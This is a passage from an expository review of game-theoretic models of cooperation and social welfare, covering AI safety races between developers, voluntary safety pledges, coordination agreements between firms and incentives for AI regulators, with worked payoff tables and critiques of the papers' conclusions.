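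The experiment shows that the two targets can differ on a network. It doesn't show how large the welfare gain is, because Nguyen and colleagues rescaled cost and welfare to run from 0 to 1 in the comparison. If the gain is small, an institution with limited funds might reasonably choose 2.6.

The institution can also stop paying more easily because the model has no mutation. A lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns 7.2, while a cooperator can earn at most 4 without a reward. With mutation, a single error could therefore start defection spreading again, and the institution would need to keep watching and be ready to resume payments. The model does not include the cost of this monitoring, even though the local rule requires information about every player's neighbours.

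### The wider argument

Monitoring is a cost that models of cooperation often leave out. In their 2026 review, *Cooperation versus social welfare*, Han and colleagues argue that such hidden costs are common in the mechanisms that sustain cooperation and in the policies built on them. The review covers reciprocity, optional participation, reward and punishment, and draws on both models and experiments. Their main claim is that maximizing cooperation can reduce the population's total payoff, so designers of interventions should make social welfare their primary objective. Scopus, a database of academic literature, lists 29 works that cite the review.

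The institutional models support this advice most clearly when rewards are inefficient. They support it less clearly for punishment, because strong punishment can produce both high cooperation and high welfare when few new defectors appear.

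## Commitments, regulation and safe AI development

The 2024 paper has no model of AI development. AI companies appear only in its discussion, where Han and colleagues worry that a few large firms could capture most of the profits from advanced AI. They name four mechanisms that might lead to a fairer and better outcome, but test none of them:

- a windfall clause, which is a promise by developers to share exceptionally large profits with society
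- regulatory markets, in which private regulators compete to oversee developers
- open-source development
- voluntary safety commitments.

Han's earlier work and one of the papers Ogbo co-wrote model AI developers. Two of her other papers model firms that adopt new technologies. All of this work bears on whether increasing a desired behaviour is worth the cost.

### A race between safe and unsafe developers

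In *To regulate or not* (2019, final version published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled developers racing to dominate a market through AI. Each developer needs W rounds of work to win a prize B, and all share a smaller market benefit b in every round. A safe developer bears a cost c per round and works at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and works at a higher speed s, but with probability p a disaster wipes out everything it has earned. If two developers finish together, they split the prize.

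When the prize is close and much larger than the benefits along the way, two thresholds decide the outcome:

- Safe work is better for the developers as a group if p is above 1 − 1/s. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones, but they reach it s times as fast.
- Safe work spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer who races against a safe one takes the whole prize.

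If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%:

| Risk of disaster | What developers end up doing | What is better for them as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe work | Safe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

In the paper's model, with W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and no monitoring, developers earn 51 each per round if everyone works safely. If everyone works unsafely, they earn 77 × (1 − p) each, which is 31 at a risk of 60% and 69 at a risk of 10%. A rule that made everyone work safely would therefore raise the average payoff by about two-thirds at the higher risk and lower it by about a quarter at the lower risk, not counting the cost of enforcement.

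The case for taking risks depends heavily on measuring payoffs per round. Over a whole race, each safe developer earns 5,100, and each unsafe developer earns 5,133 if no disaster happens, so safe development is better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 0.6%. The per-round measure overstates the value of speed unless developers move straight on to another race or society gains a great deal from having the technology sooner.

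Han and colleagues also examined races with more than two teams. In these races, developers work unsafely against their common interest under a wider range of conditions, and there are no longer any conditions under which they choose safety voluntarily. This is because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team that wins.

If the prize is far away, the benefits of each round matter more and safe developers usually prevail. The dilemma can then reverse, with developers working safely at some combinations of risk and monitoring even though unsafe work would earn them more as a group. In those cases, less monitoring raises welfare.

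### Punishing only broken pledges

A regulator that punishes all unsafe work will help in the middle zone and do harm in the low-risk zone. It may not know which zone it is in, because the risks of a new technology are hard to measure until people use it widely.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues used the race model to look for a way to avoid over-regulation. In their model, a sanction slows the offender. If an institution cuts the speed of every unsafe developer by 1, a developer who would have worked at 1.5 works at 0.5. That is slower than a safe rival, so the unsafe developer loses the race however low the risk is. At a risk of 10%, the sanction lowers the average payoff from 69 to 51.

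Alternatively, two developers can pledge before the race to work safely, which slightly lowers the payoff of those who commit. If either refuses, there is no agreement, and even a developer who was willing to sign works unsafely. Only a developer who signs and then works unsafely faces a sanction, from its partner or from an institution. A partner who punishes also slows its own development.

This arrangement aligns private and common interests. When a willing signer meets a refuser, both work unsafely and earn the same, so their earnings differ only when they meet their own kind. Two signers earn 51 each, less the cost of the agreement, and two refusers earn 77 × (1 − p) each. Signing therefore starts to spread at almost exactly the level of risk at which safe work becomes better for the group.

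The simulation results are broadly consistent. Unsafe developers who never signed dominated at low risk, and signers who punished cheats dominated in the lower part of the middle zone. At higher risks, the most common developers worked safely without signing.

Han and colleagues compared pledges with punishment of all unsafe work. When punishing slowed the punisher only a little, universal punishment suppressed unsafe work across much of the low-risk zone, where unsafe work was beneficial. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender, unsafe work remained common across much of the middle zone. Pledges improved on universal punishment in both cases, although in the second some developers signed and then cheated. Results were similar when an institution enforced the pledges.

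Pledges are most valuable when the regulator is unsure of the risk. If the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 60%, compulsory safety gives an average payoff of 51 and no rule gives about 50. If pledges lead developers to work unsafely when the risk is 10% and safely when it is 60%, the average payoff is about 60, before subtracting the costs of arranging and enforcing the agreements.

However, this benefit requires developers to learn how risky their work is. In the model, they learn this by copying whoever has done well over many races. They could not learn this way about a disaster that can happen only once.

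The paper also reports how often developers work unsafely but not social welfare, and it leaves the institution's costs to future work. Punishing only developers who break a signed commitment should cost less than punishing everyone who works unsafely, but the institution would still have to inspect every developer who signed.

### Firms that pay to agree

Ogbo's work on prior commitments concerns a different problem, in which the best outcome is for firms to make different choices. In *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020; final article in *Adaptive Behavior*, 2022), Ogbo, Elragig and Han studied firms that choose between a high-benefit technology, H, and a low-benefit one, L. If both firms choose the same technology, each receives only a fraction α of its benefit, so a low α means fierce competition.

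The paper uses two versions of the game, which Ogbo's later work calls Game 1 and Game 2. At α = 0.5, the payoffs after investment costs are:

| | Both adopt H | One adopts each | Both adopt L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 2 each | 5 for H, 1 for L | 0 each |
| Game 2 | 0.5 each | 2 for H, 1 for L | 0 each |

In both games, two firms that adopt different technologies earn 2 more in total than two firms that both adopt H. But in Game 1 neither firm wants to be the one that adopts L. A firm can therefore pay to propose an agreement in which the firm with H compensates the firm with L so that both end up with the same payoff. If the agreement costs 1 to arrange, each firm in Game 1 earns 2.5 instead of 2.

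Ogbo and colleagues proved that firms proposing such agreements have the evolutionary advantage if the arrangement cost is less than the amount that splitting adds to the pair's total payoff and a firm that breaks the agreement owes enough compensation. In Game 1, with α = 0.5 and an arrangement cost of 1, the compensation must exceed 0.25. The agreement raises the pair's welfare under the same cost condition, so in this model paying for more commitment is worthwhile in roughly the cases where commitment spreads.

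The advantage disappears as competition weakens. In Game 1, agreements stop being viable at an α of about 0.66 if they cost 0.1 to arrange, 0.58 if they cost 1 and 0.50 if they cost 2. Above those levels, agreements bring little benefit and can reduce welfare, especially when selection is weak and firms keep proposing unprofitable ones. At α = 0.7, for example, two firms earn a total of 6.4 if both adopt H but only 6 if they split, so an agreement to split loses money even if it costs nothing to arrange.

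Agreements among larger groups raised welfare whenever the market did not have room for everyone to adopt H, but free-riding makes them harder to sustain. For example, in a market with five firms and room for two adopters of H, with the payoffs of Game 1 and α = 0.5, each firm earns an average of 2.6 under the best split and 0.2 if all five adopt H. An agreement can therefore raise the group's total payoff by up to 12. But once the arrangement cost exceeds about 1.05, firms that pay to propose agreements lose out to firms that only accept them. Many agreements that would raise welfare are therefore unlikely to last if the firms have to arrange them.

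### Splitting a budget between joining and complying

An outside body can take over arranging agreements. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo and colleagues gave such a body a budget of u per firm. It spends a share γ on rewarding firms that join an agreement and the rest on compliance, either rewarding firms that keep the agreement or punishing firms that break it. Every unit spent changes the recipient's payoff by one unit. The simulations use the two games above with 100 firms, β = 0.1 and an arrangement cost of 1 that the two firms share.

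When the whole budget went to compliance, coordination rose with u in both games, and reward produced more coordination than punishment. The best split between compliance and participation depended on the game. At u = 1, shifting the budget towards participation steadily reduced coordination under reward in Game 1, almost to zero. In Game 2, coordination under reward stayed near its maximum until participation took about 90% of the budget, while punishment worked best when about 60% went to participation.

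When Ogbo and colleagues varied the budget and the split together, they reported these gaps in the frequency of coordination:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward ahead | 1.5 percentage points (u ≈ 0.6, γ ≈ 0.1) | 31 points (u ≈ 1.0, γ ≈ 0.1) |
| Punishment ahead | 7.5 points (u ≈ 0.9, γ ≈ 0.3) | 11 points (u ≈ 0.9, γ ≈ 0.6) |

Reward had a clear advantage in Game 2, but punishment usually did better in Game 1, particularly when the budget was divided fairly evenly. The abstract's statement that reward "consistently" achieves more coordination is therefore too strong.

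None of these figures measures welfare, because the paper does not subtract the budget. A rough calculation suggests that subtracting it could change the ranking. Where punishment's lead is largest in Game 1, the extra coordination is worth about 0.075 per firm, assuming both firms would otherwise adopt H. Each punishment costs the institution 0.63 and the firm another 0.63, whereas a reward at this efficiency only transfers money from the institution to the firm. If punishment were necessary in more than about 6% of cases, it would produce less welfare than reward despite the extra coordination.

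### Regulators need a reason to regulate

In the models so far, an institution is assumed to enforce the rules whenever it should. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, including Ogbo, Han and Duong, 2024) drops that assumption. Its model has three populations. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement.

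In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce anything. Enforcement only adds to their costs, so they stop enforcing and developers stop paying for safety. Harsher punishments for developers make no difference, because regulators don't impose them. Users still adopt AI if unsafe AI is better than nothing, but reject it if unsafe AI harms them.

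One of the two remedies Alalawi and colleagues tried pays regulators a reward for each unsafe developer they catch. This can start enforcement but has trouble sustaining it, because once developers comply there is nobody left to catch. Regulators then relax, unsafe development returns and the cycle can begin again.

The other remedy relies on users who trust AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. Regulators then lose their funding if they don't enforce. When all developers comply, a regulator's gain from enforcing is

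(funding × share of users who trust) − cost of enforcement

With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, enforcement pays if more than an eighth of users trust. At a cost of 5, it doesn't pay even if everyone trusts. In the simulations, conditional trust could likewise produce safe development and widespread adoption at the low cost, but not at the high one.

Alalawi and colleagues report behaviour, not total welfare, but their payoffs can be used to compare welfare. The table shows the combined payoffs of one user, one developer and one regulator, with the regulator's funding treated as a transfer from elsewhere and unsafe AI assumed to give users a tenth of the benefit of safe AI.

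| Outcome | Enforcement costs 0.5 | Enforcement costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Users adopt safe AI under enforcement | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Users adopt unsafe AI without enforcement | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Users do not adopt AI | 0 | 0 |

Enforcement is worthwhile here if it is cheap, but expensive enforcement leaves the three parties worse off than unsafe AI would, even though it makes development safer. Conditional trust can also cause harm here, because users refuse a technology that would have benefited them.

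If unsafe AI harms users, they will not adopt it without enforcement, so the comparison is between 2.5 with enforcement and 0 without it. Even expensive regulation is then worth having, but regulators won't provide it because their funding of 4 doesn't cover the cost. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 for regulators who enforce would cover the shortfall. A reward for catching unsafe developers would not, because it pays nothing when everyone complies. Alalawi and colleagues similarly recommend that governments invest in their own capacity to assess AI systems and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective.

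Other models show the same sensitivity to cost. In *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), regulators shift towards inaction as the cost of regulating rises, but they are more willing to regulate when failing to act does more damage to their reputation.

Users can also help oversee AI development. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), they can pay to monitor an AI system over repeated interactions, but weak enforcement still allows unsafe development to persist. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), users can pay for investigative coverage of developers, which supports safe development if the coverage is accurate enough and neither coverage nor safety costs too much. In both cases, any calculation of welfare should include what users spend.

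### Setting incentives by welfare

These papers model what could happen under stated assumptions. None of the models is calibrated to real developers, so the risks and payoffs above are illustrations rather than estimates. The advice that follows is inferred from the models.

Enforcement is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds its cost, and the benefit depends on how far the risk is above the level at which safe work becomes better. In the race model, making everyone work safely is worth about 20 per developer per round at a risk of 60%, but only about 1 at a risk of 35%. A regulator with substantial inspection costs should therefore not enforce safety in some cases where safe work would be better.

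A sanction can also be larger than needed to offset the offender's gain. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, cutting an offender's speed by 0.5 removes its whole advantage. A cut of 1 adds almost nothing to safety but doubles the harm to any developer the regulator punishes by mistake. Where the speed advantage is greater, a cut of 0.5 is too small, and Han and colleagues found that it worked less well in the middle zone.

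The most important omission is harm to people outside the race. In the main version of the race model, a disaster hurts only the unsafe developer. Han and colleagues also consider a version in which the other developers share the loss, but nobody outside the race loses anything in either version. With the payoffs above, safe work becomes better for the developers once the risk of a disaster reaches about 34%. If outsiders lose as much as the developer does, safe work becomes better for developers and outsiders taken together at a risk of about 17%. If outsiders lose ten times as much, that threshold falls to about 3%.

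Outsiders may also gain from getting useful technology sooner, which would raise the threshold again. But if a serious accident could do far more damage than its developer could lose, much of what the race model treats as beneficial risk-taking would reduce social welfare. In that case, voluntary pledges alone would also allow too much unsafe work, because developers who refuse to sign consider only their own losses when they weigh the risk.
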